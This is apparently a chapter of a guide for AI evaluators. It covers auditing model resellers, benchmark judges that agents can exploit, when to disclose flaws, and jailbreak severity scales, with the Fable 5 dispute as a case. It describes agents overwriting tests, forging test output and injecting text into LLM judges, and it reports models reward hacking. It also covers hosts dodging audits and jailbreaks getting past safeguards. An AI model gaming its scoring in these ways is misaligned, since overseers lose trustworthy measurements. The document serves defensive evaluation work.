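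The resellers' version looked safer. Against one jailbreak, it scored about 0.67 for harmfulness, compared with 0.90 for Google's service, on a scale where higher is worse. The lower score may reflect less competent answers, since accuracy on medical questions fell from 84% to 37% and the judge gave higher scores to answers that were valid as well as harmful. GPT-5-mini looked less safe at one reseller, where it scored 0.04 against 0.02 at OpenAI. Zhang and colleagues point out that this is double, but with 100 requests and three trials, a difference of 0.02 is weak evidence of a lost safeguard.

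Refusals also vary when nothing about the host changes. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) varied the random seed and temperature for four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, and even the most stable model changed its decision on 18.4% of prompts. A single request that one host answers and another refuses is therefore weak evidence of a bypass. The paired test used earlier to compare two versions works equally well for two hosts.

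### Diagnosing a difference between routes

The evaluator should begin by pinning requests to a single host, because random routing can hide a serious bypass. Suppose one host complies with 30% of harmful requests, the others comply with 2%, and the router sends 5% of traffic to the weak host. The overall rate is 0.05 × 30% + 0.95 × 2% = 3.4%, which is hard to distinguish from 2% in a test of a few hundred prompts. Yet if the router chooses independently each time, someone who sends 50 requests has a 92% chance of reaching the weak host at least once (1 − 0.95⁵⁰).

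On OpenRouter, a researcher can name the only host she will accept or list the hosts she wants to avoid. *Wrong and More Confident* explains that listing hosts to avoid is risky because a name that no longer matches any host excludes nothing, and the request goes through anyway. She should name the one host she wants and turn fallbacks off, so that she gets an error if that host is unavailable instead of another host's answer.

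For every answer, she logs the host named in the response, the model and version string, the time, the token counts and any notice that a filter blocked the request. The router's report of the host's name is unverified, but token counts offer a partial check. For three test messages, OpenRouter billed the false Maverick endpoint for 20, 43 and 24 input tokens. Those counts match Gemma 4's exactly, while Maverick's are 15, 40 and 21. However, a normal count doesn't rule out hidden text. Five of the models that Parikh tested gave the current date, although the billed input didn't include it.

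She then tests the routes concurrently and in random order, as she would two versions of a model. She also sends all the requests from one country, because moderation can vary with location. Lipphardt and colleagues sent 1,118 sensitive queries to 15 models from 12 locations. Gemini 2.5 Flash moderated the same German political statements about 74% more often when the queries came from India than when they came from Brazil. An evaluator who reached one host from Mumbai and another from São Paulo could mistake this effect of location for a difference between hosts.

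Testing one host twice as a control shows how much of a gap the method produces. If that host complies with 6% of requests in one run and 7% in the next, while the other host complies with 18%, the method is unlikely to have caused the gap. If the control runs differ by ten points, the researcher needs more data. She should also repeat the comparison on another day, since an outage or an update may have caused the difference.

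Next, she specifies every setting she can, including the temperature, reasoning effort and system prompt. In Parikh's follow-up, the Kimi K2.5 endpoint used 19 more input tokens than its peers, but only one more when Parikh supplied a system prompt. The host had probably been adding a default prompt, which Parikh's replaced. Such additions can mislead an equality test. By Parikh's account, *AgentProv* found that Gao and colleagues' test rejected 67% of genuine models when a host had added a prompt.

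A change in reasoning effort is just as easy to mistake for a change of model. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) describes an audit method that flagged 78% of substituted models and only 8% of small changes in temperature, but also 61% of changes between minimal and high reasoning effort on the same model. If a safety gap closes once the settings match, the model is probably the same and the gap comes from the host's defaults. The gap is still worth reporting, because most customers will use those defaults.

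The last comparison is with the developer's API and, for open weights, with a copy that the evaluator runs on hardware she controls. Her copy has the trained refusals but no classifier, so it can help separate the possible explanations. If the developer's API complies with 1% of her requests, her copy with 9% and the host with 10%, the host is behaving like the bare weights, probably because the classifier is missing. If the host complied with 25%, a missing classifier could not explain the gap between the host and her copy, and she would suspect another model, heavy compression or an added prompt. If requests pinned to each host did well but unpinned requests did badly, she would look at failover. For a closed model, her only baseline is the developer's API, with whatever filters and fallbacks it contains.

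### Limits of black-box tests

None of this proves which weights a host is running. Parikh's method cannot distinguish Kimi K2.5 with reasoning turned off from Kimi K2 under a false name, because the two give the same one-word answers. It also picks the nearest model from a fixed list, so it would identify a model missing from the list as a related model. Zhang and colleagues tested their fingerprinting method on endpoints they had built themselves. It wrongly flagged honest endpoints 3% of the time and missed 5% of substitutions. At that rate, an audit of 96 honest endpoints would wrongly flag about three.

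Asking the model its name gives even weaker evidence. Cai and colleagues found that a system prompt identifying a model as Llama often hid the model's real identity, and that questions about size or compression got reliable answers less than 5% of the time. The false Maverick identified itself as Gemma 4 in two of three samples, but Parikh relied on this only because the fingerprint and token counts agreed with it.

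A dishonest host can also try to evade an audit by recognising well-known test prompts and sending only those to the genuine model, or by substituting a cheaper model for a small share of requests. Substituting a small share still saves the host money, and *API-TAIL* treats it as the hardest case to detect. Cai and colleagues see more promise in trusted execution environments, secure areas of a processor that can certify what software is running, but hosts would have to adopt them. A certificate that covered only the weights would not show whether a classifier was on.

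An evaluator can support a narrower claim about how many of the tested requests each route complied with on particular dates and with particular settings. Zhang and colleagues similarly call a measured difference a "divergence", refer to evidence for substitution only when a fingerprint matches a specific other model, and do not infer that the seller meant to deceive.

The companies' records can reveal more than outside tests, but contacting the companies may change what the evaluator is measuring. Zhang and colleagues informed the official developers and researchers whose papers had used shadow APIs. They did not contact the resellers during the audit or follow-up, in case the endpoints changed or vanished. Parikh finished testing first, then wrote to the host of the false Maverick and to OpenRouter on 14 October, before publishing. The host replied that it was serving Meta's official release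 but did not address the token counts. OpenRouter found the requests in its own records and reproduced the counts the next day. By 20 October, OpenRouter no longer listed the endpoint and requests to it failed.

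## When is a benchmark judge vulnerable, and who needs to know first?

SWE-bench Verified gives a model 500 bug reports from Python projects and asks it to fix each bug. A program then runs tests that failed before the fix and should now pass, along with tests that passed before and should still pass. The model gets credit for a task only if every test passes. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) showed that adding one nine-line file to a submission could make the test software report success on almost every task, even if the bug was still there.

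A judge that passes bad answers in this way is vulnerable. A judge that rejects correct answers also produces wrong scores, but nobody can use that error to raise their own score.

### How judges score answers, and how they fail

A program can score an answer by comparing it with an answer key, running tests or inspecting the computer on which the model worked. A language model judge receives a prompt containing the task, the marking instructions and the answer, and replies with a verdict. WebArena, a benchmark for navigating websites, uses a program to look for expected words in the answer on some tasks, and a language model to decide whether the answer is close enough to the correct one on others.

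Scoring is harder when the benchmark tests agents, models that can run commands and edit files over many steps, because an agent may be able to tamper with the judge. Wang and colleagues reviewed reported cases of cheating and sorted the underlying defects into eight classes. In one of the most damaging, the agent and the scorer share a machine, so the agent can alter the tests, the software that runs them or the file that holds the score. FrontierSWE, a set of 17 long programming tasks, took its final score from a folder the agent could write to. Two related defects can exist even when the agent and the scorer run on separate machines. The scorer may accept a report from the agent's side without checking it, or it may run part of the answer as code, which gives that code the scorer's permissions.

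Other benchmarks leave their answers accessible. NetArena, which tests network management, published the answers to 5,000 of its questions in its public code repository. MLE-bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, kept its answers in a protected folder, but its data split was predictable, so anyone with the original public data could recompute the answers.

A language model judge can be manipulated if the benchmark pastes the answer into the judge's prompt without clear markers around it. The judge may then treat a sentence in the answer as a grading instruction. WebArena had this defect, along with a weak matching rule that accepted any answer containing the expected word, so a long list of guesses could earn credit. The last two classes of defect are faulty scoring logic, such as a crash that doesn't count as a failure, and excessive permissions. Excessive permissions rarely break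 a benchmark on their own, but they make other defects worse.

An evaluator who suspects a defect can start by submitting an empty answer to every task, a check from Wang and colleagues' list for benchmark designers. Any task that scores above zero has faulty logic. She can then try answers she knows are wrong. If the judge is a language model, she can send it the same wrong answers with and without the suspect text and report how often the verdict changes.

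She should do all this on her own copy of the benchmark, since a false score on a public leaderboard would mislead people. She should also leave the scoring program untouched and use only the information and actions available to a tested model. Editing the scoring program would show only that someone who controls it can fake a score, which is true of every benchmark.

### The Berkeley audits

In April 2026, a team at the University of California, Berkeley, led by the PhD student Hao Wang, reported an audit of eight agent benchmarks. According to *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026), the team's exploit agent solved no tasks but scored 100% or nearly 100% on six of the benchmarks, about 98% on GAIA, which tests general assistants, and 73% on OSWorld, which tests the use of a desktop computer. In a wider scan of 13 benchmarks, the same group confirmed 45 exploits.

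The paper by Wang and colleagues followed in May and introduced BenchJack, a tool that directs a coding agent through an audit. The agent first maps how a benchmark runs and where the tested model's output reaches the scorer. It then checks the code for each of the eight classes of defect, with help from conventional code-scanning programs. Finally, it writes an exploit, runs it and revises it to raise the score. The exploit must run the benchmark in the official way and may not change any of the benchmark's code beforehand.

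BenchJack produced a working exploit for each of the ten benchmarks in the study. On nine of them, the exploit earned credit for nearly every task, including all 369 in OSWorld. On AgentBench, it earned credit for only 300 of 903 tasks because the flaw it used affected just one of the five task types.

The tool also listed 219 flaws, a less certain result than the ten exploits because the scan records flaws before the tool tries to exploit them. Most affected either a single task or an entire benchmark. One benchmark-wide flaw can make a total score meaningless, while dozens of single-task flaws may barely change it. Flaws in judge prompts ranked among the mildest, but the paper lists only one of the ten benchmarks, WebArena, as using a language model judge, so the ranking is weak evidence about the language models that score safety tests.

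Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the audits don't show models cheating in these ways during ordinary testing, and that some of the exploits might be hard for a model to devise. But they cite other evidence that models look for such shortcuts. The developer of IQuest-Coder-V1, a coding model, claimed a score of 81.4% on SWE-bench, but the model had obtained about a quarter of its correct answers by copying the real fixes from the projects' histories. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, saw OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet exploit the scoring in more than 30% of its test runs.

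### Repairs that held and repairs that failed

Wang and colleagues had a second coding agent repair each benchmark, then ran BenchJack on the repaired copy. Almost all of the original exploits stopped working, but BenchJack often found new ones. In the seven benchmarks below, the first exploit had succeeded on nearly every task.

| Benchmark | Tasks still exploitable after one round of repairs | Remaining weakness |
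|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 228 of 241 (95%) | The agent controls the machine that runs the tests |
| SkillsBench | 79 of 88 (90%) | The agent and the scorer share a machine |
| SWE-bench Verified | 400 of 500 (80%) | The scorer trusts test output that a submission can forge |
| NetArena | 3,487 of 5,030 (69%) | The scorer runs submitted code inside its own program |
| SWE-bench Pro | 171 of 731 (23%) | Submissions can forge test output in some Python projects |
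| OSWorld | 29 of 369 (8%) | Some tasks give credit for declaring them impossible |
| WebArena | 52 of 812 (6%) | The scorer matches short answers too loosely |

The paper's overview lists 89 tasks for Terminal-Bench, so the 241 must come from a different version or way of counting.

The best predictor of whether a repair held was whether the agent could change the record that the scorer read. If it couldn't, the benchmark could be improved step by step. After three rounds of repairs, BenchJack could no longer exploit any task in OSWorld or WebArena, and it could exploit fewer than 10% of the tasks in AgentBench and SWE-bench Pro. When the agent and the scorer shared a machine, the agent could overwrite or work around each repair, and only a redesign would have helped. The researchers repaired their own copies of the benchmarks, so these results don't show that the versions people download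 are now safe.

### Did the benchmark owners hear first?

The BenchJack paper doesn't mention notifying the benchmarks' maintainers before publication, either in its main text or in its discussion of the risks of releasing the tool. Buntz doesn't mention it either. The maintainers may have heard privately, but these accounts don't establish whether or when they did.

The paper includes code for its exploits, and the tool is free to download. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could use it to cheat on leaderboards or to find more serious vulnerabilities in the computers that run benchmarks. They propose that designers use the tool and the checklist to fix flaws early, and judge that the release does more good than harm.

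Private notice would have been most useful for the flaws that endanger more than the score. In AgentBench and OSWorld, the scorer ran text that the agent controlled as if it were code. A badly behaved model could therefore run commands on the computer that was grading it, and in AgentBench it could go on to take over the host machine. These are ordinary software vulnerabilities, and a conventional private report followed by a patch would have suited them well, because they endanger everyone who runs the benchmarks and those users can protect themselves by installing the patch. Both flaws were successfully repaired by reading the text as data instead of running it.

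Advance notice would have done less to protect the scores. The maintainers of OSWorld and WebArena could probably have fixed most of the problem in a few weeks. Terminal-Bench needed a redesign, which would have taken longer than most finders would wait to publish, but its maintainers could still have used the notice period to prepare a warning or stop accepting new leaderboard entries.

### Three audits of answer keys and tests

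OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 as a cleaned-up selection of tasks from an older benchmark, and later audited its own selection. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, February 2026) reports a review of 138 tasks that o3 did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers examined each task, and they found serious problems in 82 of them (59.4%). In most of these, the tests required a particular way of writing the fix or checked for features that the task description never mentioned.

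These tests reject correct answers. Wang and colleagues cite the audit as evidence of the opposite error, tests that incorrect answers could pass. OpenAI's sample was poorly suited to finding that error, because o3 would tend to "solve" tasks that accept bad repairs. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16% of the full benchmark, and the audit provides little evidence about the 362 tasks that nobody reviewed.

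OpenAI also found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or details of the problem text for some tasks, which suggests that the models had seen those tasks in training. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark and recommended SWE-bench Pro instead.

A few months later, OpenAI withdrew that recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks. An automated filter flagged 286 of them for closer review. A researcher working with AI agents then judged 200 tasks broken, while a separate group of engineers, five per task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. Many of the tests were again too strict, but this audit also found tests that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers chose this as the most common problem for 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks,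 compared with 4.1% in the agent-assisted review.

EVMbench tests whether AI agents can find, repair and exploit vulnerabilities in smart contracts, which are programs that run on a blockchain. OpenAI and the investment firm Paradigm released it on 18 February 2026, with an answer key of 120 vulnerabilities from 40 earlier security audits. Twelve days later, the security company OpenZeppelin (2026) published a review of part of the key, concluding that at least four entries rated as highly severe were not vulnerabilities. According to one entry, an attacker could reuse a signed payment voucher on a different network, but the contract ties each signature to a single network. A model would score higher for repeating these mistakes than for correctly leaving them out.

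Neither OpenZeppelin, which audited EVMbench, nor OpenAI, which audited SWE-bench Pro, says whether the benchmark's owners were told before the public. Private notice would have gained little in either case, because the tasks are public, other experts can check the claims, and none of the findings gives a model a general way to cheat. A few days' notice might have let the owners catch a mistake in the audit. This would have been worthwhile for EVMbench, because OpenZeppelin sells security audits and is developing its own AI tools, so it has a commercial interest in how such tools are measured. OpenZeppelin also asked for a defined process for reassessing disputed entries, which would give future reviewers somewhere to send their objections.

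### Who should hear first about each kind of flaw

None of these audits includes a general rule for when to tell a benchmark's owner, so the division below is a proposal, based on what someone could do with the published finding.

A finder can usually publish errors in a benchmark's answer key at once, because delay only prolongs them. These errors can affect safety. OpenAI uses evaluation results in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, its policy for managing severe risks from its models. A test that rejects correct answers could make a model look less capable than it is, and a developer might then release it with too few precautions. But if the benchmark keeps its answers secret, the finder should publish only the number of faulty entries and send the corrections to the owner, because publishing the corrections would reveal the answers.

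Disclosing an exploitable judge takes more care because the models under test may learn to use the exploit. OpenAI warns that public benchmarks and their solutions can end up in training data, and so can published exploits. An agent with internet access might also find the exploit during a test. The risk is greater if a developer trains a model by rewarding high scores on the benchmark, since this reinforces any behaviour that raises the score, including cheating. Buntz reports that in METR's tests the rate of cheating reached 100% on certain tasks where the model could see the scoring code. Seeing the code may not have been the only cause, but the result is a reason not to publish a working exploit before the maintainer has had a chance to respond. The finder can meanwhile warn the public that the scores are unreliable.

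If the defect lies in shared software, the software's maintainers may need to know before the benchmark's owner. The Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, ran into a few problems with Harbor, a framework for running agent benchmarks, and contributed fixes, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. FrontierSWE and SkillsBench also run on Harbor, so a scoring defect in the framework could affect them as well as SWE-Bench Pro.

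A safety benchmark whose judge passes unsafe answers can also lead a developer to release a model that fails the developer's own safety threshold. The audits described here all examined capability benchmarks, so this example is hypothetical. Suppose a developer will release a model only if fewer than 5% of its answers are unsafe. The true rate is 8%, but the judge misses half of the unsafe answers, so the measured rate is 4% and the developer releases the model to the public. Developers who are currently using the score to decide on a release need to know most urgently, and they should be told at the same time as the benchmark's owner.

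Publishing the details may also be dangerous. A writing style that hides unsafe content from the judge may also hide it from a classifier that protects a live service, especially if both use the same language model. Describing the style would then give readers a jailbreak. The evaluator should ask the developers whether they use the judge to protect a live service before she describes the style in public. She can still publish the size of the error, so that readers know the 4% is too low.

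### What a repair involves

A maintainer who patches a scorer has to check that the old exploit fails, that a fresh attempt to break the scorer also fails, and that honest answers still pass. The fresh attempt matters because, in the BenchJack results, testing only the old exploits would have made SWE-bench Verified look repaired. The maintainer should also give the benchmark a new version number and attach it to every score, so that nobody compares results from the old scorer with results from the new one.

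The old entries also need new scores. If the answer key was wrong and the maintainer has kept the models' answers, a program can mark them again in minutes. Broken tasks are almost as easy to correct for if the maintainer has results for each task. With only the totals, the correction can be impossible. For example, the best pass rate that OpenAI cites for SWE-bench Pro is 80.3%, and about 30% of the tasks are broken. The sound tasks are worth only 70 points, so at least 10 points must come from broken ones. The model's pass rate on the sound tasks could be anywhere from 72% (50.3 / 70), if it passed every broken task, to 100%, if it passed a third of the broken ones.

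After a model exploits a flaw in a benchmark's judge, getting a valid score usually requires new runs. Removing the quarter of IQuest-Coder-V1's correct answers that it copied would lower its score from 81.4% to about 61%, but that could be too low, because the model might have solved some of those tasks itself if it had been unable to copy. If the developer has withdrawn a closed model, nobody can repeat the test, and the maintainer can only mark the old score as unverified.

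Finally, the maintainer has to tell people who relied on the old scores. A note on the leaderboard reaches those who return to it. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page labels the benchmark "Flawed" and states that Epoch runs 484 of the 500 tasks and significantly upgraded its testing software in February 2026. These details help readers see why scores from different months may not be comparable. A company that chose a model a year ago may never look at the page again, so the maintainer should also write to the developers who advertised the affected scores and ask them to correct their claims.

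### The argument for publishing everything at once

While the finder of a flaw stays silent, companies and researchers keep relying on scores she knows are wrong. Secrecy may not protect much, since the scoring code is often public and anyone can now search it with a free tool. A private report can also go to someone with a stake in the results. OpenAI helped develop both SWE-bench Verified and EVMbench, which rank its models alongside its competitors'. Outsiders could not be sure that such an owner hadn't used its advance knowledge, even if it behaved perfectly.

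These are good reasons for an early warning, but a warning doesn't have to include a working exploit. A company can stop relying on a score once it knows the score is unreliable. The exploit is useful mainly as proof, and the finder can give it privately to the maintainer and to an independent researcher who is willing to confirm publicly that it works. Involving an outsider also helps with the conflict of interest, because the owner is no longer the only one with advance knowledge. The free tool weakens the case for secrecy without removing it. Wang and colleagues note that audits of large benchmarks can be expensive, whereas a published exploit is easy to copy.

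Withholding the exploit helps least when the flaw is part of the benchmark's basic design. A competent programmer or a capable model can work out the exploit from a warning that the agent controls the machine that runs its tests.

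## Which findings should be held back from publication?

While an evaluator holds back a finding, people go on relying on a safeguard or a score that doesn't work. She can justify the delay only if it keeps something dangerous from people who don't already have it or gives somebody time to repair the flaw. In 2026 several groups published criteria for judging how serious a finding is, mostly for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. The groups consider similar factors but combine them differently.

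### Six questions to ask before publishing

The decision to hold back a finding should depend mostly on whether it would let a misuser do something he could not do before. A new model version that explains how to pick a common lock adds nothing to the many videos on the subject. But if it finds a way into a hospital's network that only a few experts could have found, publishing the finding could lead to an attack that would not otherwise happen. An evaluator can test whether the model adds a new ability by giving the same task to older models and ordinary tools and comparing the results.

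She then asks how many kinds of harm the finding could enable. CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from a Washington think tank, separates jailbreaks that work for a single prompt from those that work throughout one field or across several. Breadth matters even to someone planning a single attack, because a serious attack usually takes several steps and a narrow jailbreak may help with only one.

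A finding is also more dangerous if it takes little skill to use. CNAS asks whether a jailbreak works for one answer, a whole conversation or a long agent task in which the model does most of the work. A jailbreak that works for one answer can quickly be extended to agent tasks. CNAS reports that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, developed a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 for single exchanges within hours and extended it to agent tasks within days.

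A technique can be public to different degrees. Someone who reads a general description still has to build a working prompt, whereas anyone can copy a prompt posted on a forum.

The evaluator also needs to know whether anyone can fix the flaw. The developer of a hosted model usually can, but nobody can recall weights that people have already downloaded. She need only wait for a repair that blocks her technique and its close variants, because a model that resists every jailbreak may never exist. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt.

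Finally, someone may already be using the flaw. An evaluator can rarely tell, but the developer can search its logs. If attackers already have the technique, silence mainly leaves their potential victims uninformed, and a public warning becomes urgent. The warning can still leave out the method, since most people who might misuse it won't know it.

### Anthropic's Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale in July 2026 that turns most of these questions into a score. It is developing the scale with partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for giving trusted organisations a less restricted model for defensive security work. A shorter outline had appeared in Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The scale has four axes:

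| Axis | What it measures | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools | Other tools or weaker models can do the same | The model gives expert-level help or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences |
| Breadth of capability gain | How many targets or kinds of attack the technique works on | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many |
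| Ease of weaponization | How much effort turns the technique into a working attack | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can obtain the technique | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public or very easy to find |

Capability gain depends on whether the output would help a security expert or only a novice, while ease of weaponization depends on how skilled the attacker must be at using language models. A technique that takes weeks of careful prompting but can produce an attack few humans could write would score high on capability gain and low on ease. Unreliable output lowers the capability gain. If a jailbroken model lists 100 supposed vulnerabilities and only five are real, the attacker needs an expert to identify the five.

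An assessor scores capability gain first. If it is zero, the finding is rated CJS-0, or "informational". Otherwise she adds the four scores, and the total gives a level: low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below it. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) includes some of Anthropic's examples. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many offensive tasks rates CJS-4. An example of SQL injection, a common way of attacking databases, rates CJS-0 because it comes from ordinary tutorials.

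The level from this calculation is a floor. An assessor who thinks that the score understates the danger can raise it, but nobody can lower it. Anthropic gives three reasons for raising a level:

- A single output is severe enough by itself, such as a new critical vulnerability in widely used software.
- Nobody can block the technique soon.
- The technique becomes much more dangerous in combination with another unrepaired flaw.

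The floor stops a developer from arguing a high score down afterwards, but it does less to protect the scoring of capability gain. A developer who wants a mild rating only has to show that other tools can do the same thing, and the assessor then never considers the other three axes.

### Why Log4Shell scores differently in 2021 and today

Anthropic's worked example imagines that someone jailbreaks a model and gets it to find Log4Shell, a flaw in the Java logging component Log4j that became public in December 2021. Two of the three scenarios take place in that month, when Anthropic assumes that no other tool or model could have found the flaw. Because so many Java programs included Log4j, the jailbreak would have given an attacker a way into a vast number of systems. The capability gain in these two scenarios is therefore large, and the assessor goes on to score the other axes.

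In the last scenario, the same jailbreak produces the same result today, when every scanner detects Log4Shell, so the attacker gains nothing. The assessor scores capability gain at zero, stops, and records CJS-0. The score would be the same even if the jailbreak were on every hacking forum and worked on the first try. The model did the same thing in all three scenarios, and only the tools available to everyone else changed.

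An evaluator's reason for withholding a finding can expire. Help that only one model can give in June may be available from several by December, so the evaluator should regularly repeat the comparison with public tools and end the hold once they offer the same help.

A current model may recognise Log4Shell only because its training data describes it at length. If an evaluator tries a jailbreak on a well-known bug and the model gives the published answer, she has learned little about whether the jailbreak could help find an unknown bug. That result alone does not justify scoring the jailbreak's capability gain at zero.

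Because the baseline includes other AI models, a jailbreak of a well-guarded model scores zero if a popular model with weak safeguards already gives the same help. This is reasonable for deciding whether to publish one finding. But if every developer treated such a score as a reason not to fix its own model, the baseline would never improve.

### How secrecy lowers the score

A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores zero on discoverability. The score makes sense for a developer deciding how fast to respond, because few attackers can get hold of the technique. But an evaluator can't easily use it to decide whether to publish, because she lowered the score herself by keeping the technique confidential.

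Suppose every axis runs from 0 to 4, as capability gain does, and her technique scores 3 for capability gain, 2 for breadth and 3 for ease of weaponization. While she keeps the technique secret, discoverability is 0 and the total is 8. If she decided to publish because that total is middling, discoverability would rise to 4 and the total to 12. She should therefore score the finding twice, once as things stand and once as if she had published everything. The difference of four points is the danger that publication would add. If the technique were already on a forum, both totals would be 12 and withholding the method would achieve nothing.

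Scoring twice doesn't solve the whole problem, because the axis mixes secrecy with difficulty. A confidential technique that anyone might find by chance in an afternoon gets the same zero as one that took a specialist team months, but a hold on the first would probably fail within days. An evaluator should ask how long a competent stranger would need to find the technique independently.

The Frontier Model Forum's later draft, version 1.0 of a Jailbreak Rating Framework for cyber jailbreaks, comes closer to addressing this question. The Forum is an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, as Kumari notes in *Explained*. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*, a technique scores zero for ease of discovery if finding it takes privileged access, specialised infrastructure or heavy spending on computing,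 and 3, the top score, if anyone can look it up. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December and advises against relying on the framework in the meantime.

### What a total can hide

The Forum's draft resembles Anthropic's, with four axes that each run from 0 to 3. Simply adding the scores can produce a bad ranking. A prompt that anyone can copy, and that improves slightly on public tools across many kinds of attack, would score 1 + 3 + 3 + 3 = 10. A difficult, secret technique that extracts everything the unguarded model knows about attacking one target would score 3 + 0 + 0 + 0 = 3, though it could do far more harm if the target were a power grid. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* argues that limited jailbreaks in high-risk fields are still dangerous.

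Both drafts partly address this problem. In the Forum's draft, capability gain sets a floor and a ceiling for the other scores, while Anthropic's lets an assessor raise the level when a single output is severe enough. The Forum also says that developers should handle a jailbreak that scores zero through their usual policies and ordinary security ratings, and stresses that a zero doesn't mean the jailbreak is harmless.

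Neither draft rates a jailbreak on whether attackers are using it. Anthropic's outline mentions active use only as an example of the most severe class, such as a jailbreak that someone is using to devastate power grids or banks. Resilient Cyber sees a similar omission as the main lesson of the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the 0-to-10 scale security teams have used for nearly two decades, which rates each software flaw in isolation. The newsletter cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone worked no better than choosing at random. It also notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA has replaced repair rules based on CVSS with a method that accounts for circumstances.

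The harm a jailbreak can do also depends on the product. A jailbreak that may produce an embarrassing screenshot in a shop's chatbot could shut down a company if used on an agent that can change the company's live systems. An evaluator who has tested only the chat version of a model should ask where else the model runs before deciding that a finding is mild.

0DIN, which pays bounties for jailbreaks, has a scale for harms other than cyberattacks. Its Jailbreak Evaluation Framework covers fields such as illegal drugs, chemical and biological threats, and copyright (Thal, 2026, *JEF Framework Expansion*). Each module gives a score from 0 to 100 for how much prohibited content a model produced, and the results feed into an overall score from 0 to 10. According to 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation*, a response on one of its biological threats has to reach 70% to qualify for a bounty. The module scores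 don't measure whether a reader could have found the same content in a library, so an evaluator considering a hold would still have to check that herself.

### Claude Fable 5 and the dispute over severity

Anthropic released two versions of its newest model on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5 went to Glasswing partners, and Fable 5, which had much stronger safeguards, went to the public. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* gives the fullest account of the next three days. On the night of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials about a report by its researchers, who had jailbroken Fable. According to a source at Anthropic, the government called the company at 1 p.m. on Friday and gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, citing a national security threat but giving no further details.

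At about 5:30 that afternoon, the White House sent a letter imposing export controls. The controls barred every foreign national, including Anthropic's non-citizen staff, from using the models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls*. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. Bove (2026) calls the situation a fragile truce in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

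Amazon's researchers prompted Fable into identifying several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, writing code that showed how to exploit one. Nobody disputes this outline, but people disagree about how much the findings mattered.

Anthropic tested less capable models on the same material. Several, such as Kimi K2.7 and GPT-5.5, found the same flaws as Fable. All eight models it names, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed no capability unique to Mythos and involved only routine defensive work. On Anthropic's own scale, such a finding would have a capability gain of zero and rate CJS-0.

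The administration was more worried about the model behind the safeguards. Axios' sources said Amazon had reached parts of Mythos that threatened national security. An official said the administration did not see other models as such a threat because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. CNAS notes that in June the government called the finding a jailbreak reported by a "highly credible trusted partner", while Anthropic called it potentially narrow and said it had received only verbal evidence. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the shutdown would not have happened if Anthropic had taken the report seriously and moved to fix the flaw or pause access.

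Katie Moussouris, chief executive of Luta Security, read Amazon's report and sided with Anthropic. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of proportion to what the report contained. She said the researchers had found vulnerabilities by asking the model questions that ordinary defenders ask, which is what the model is for. Anthropic chose her as a reviewer and gave her the report, but her description is specific and agrees with Anthropic's tests.

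These tests show that the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report were within reach of weaker models, but not how far the same technique could have gone on harder problems, which was what worried officials. A better test would have checked whether jailbroken Fable could do tasks that Mythos can do and weaker models cannot. Anthropic's post gives comparative results only for the reported vulnerabilities. If Moussouris is right that the prompts were ordinary questions, the technique probably would not have worked on plainly offensive tasks, but that is an inference.

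The exploit code also doesn't fit well with the description of routine defensive work. Anthropic's July list of blocked activities classifies exploit development as high-risk, and Anthropic says it blocks automatic exploit generation. The code in Amazon's report may not have given attackers any new abilities, but the safeguard may still have failed to work as Anthropic intended. Anthropic considered the problem worth fixing and trained a new classifier that, by the company's own figures, blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, but it also causes more false alarms during ordinary coding.

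The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, examined the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. Resilient Cyber credits CAISI with verifying the 99% figure, but Anthropic's post doesn't say that. A general opinion that the safeguards are strong also doesn't establish how dangerous this particular bypass was. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said only that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

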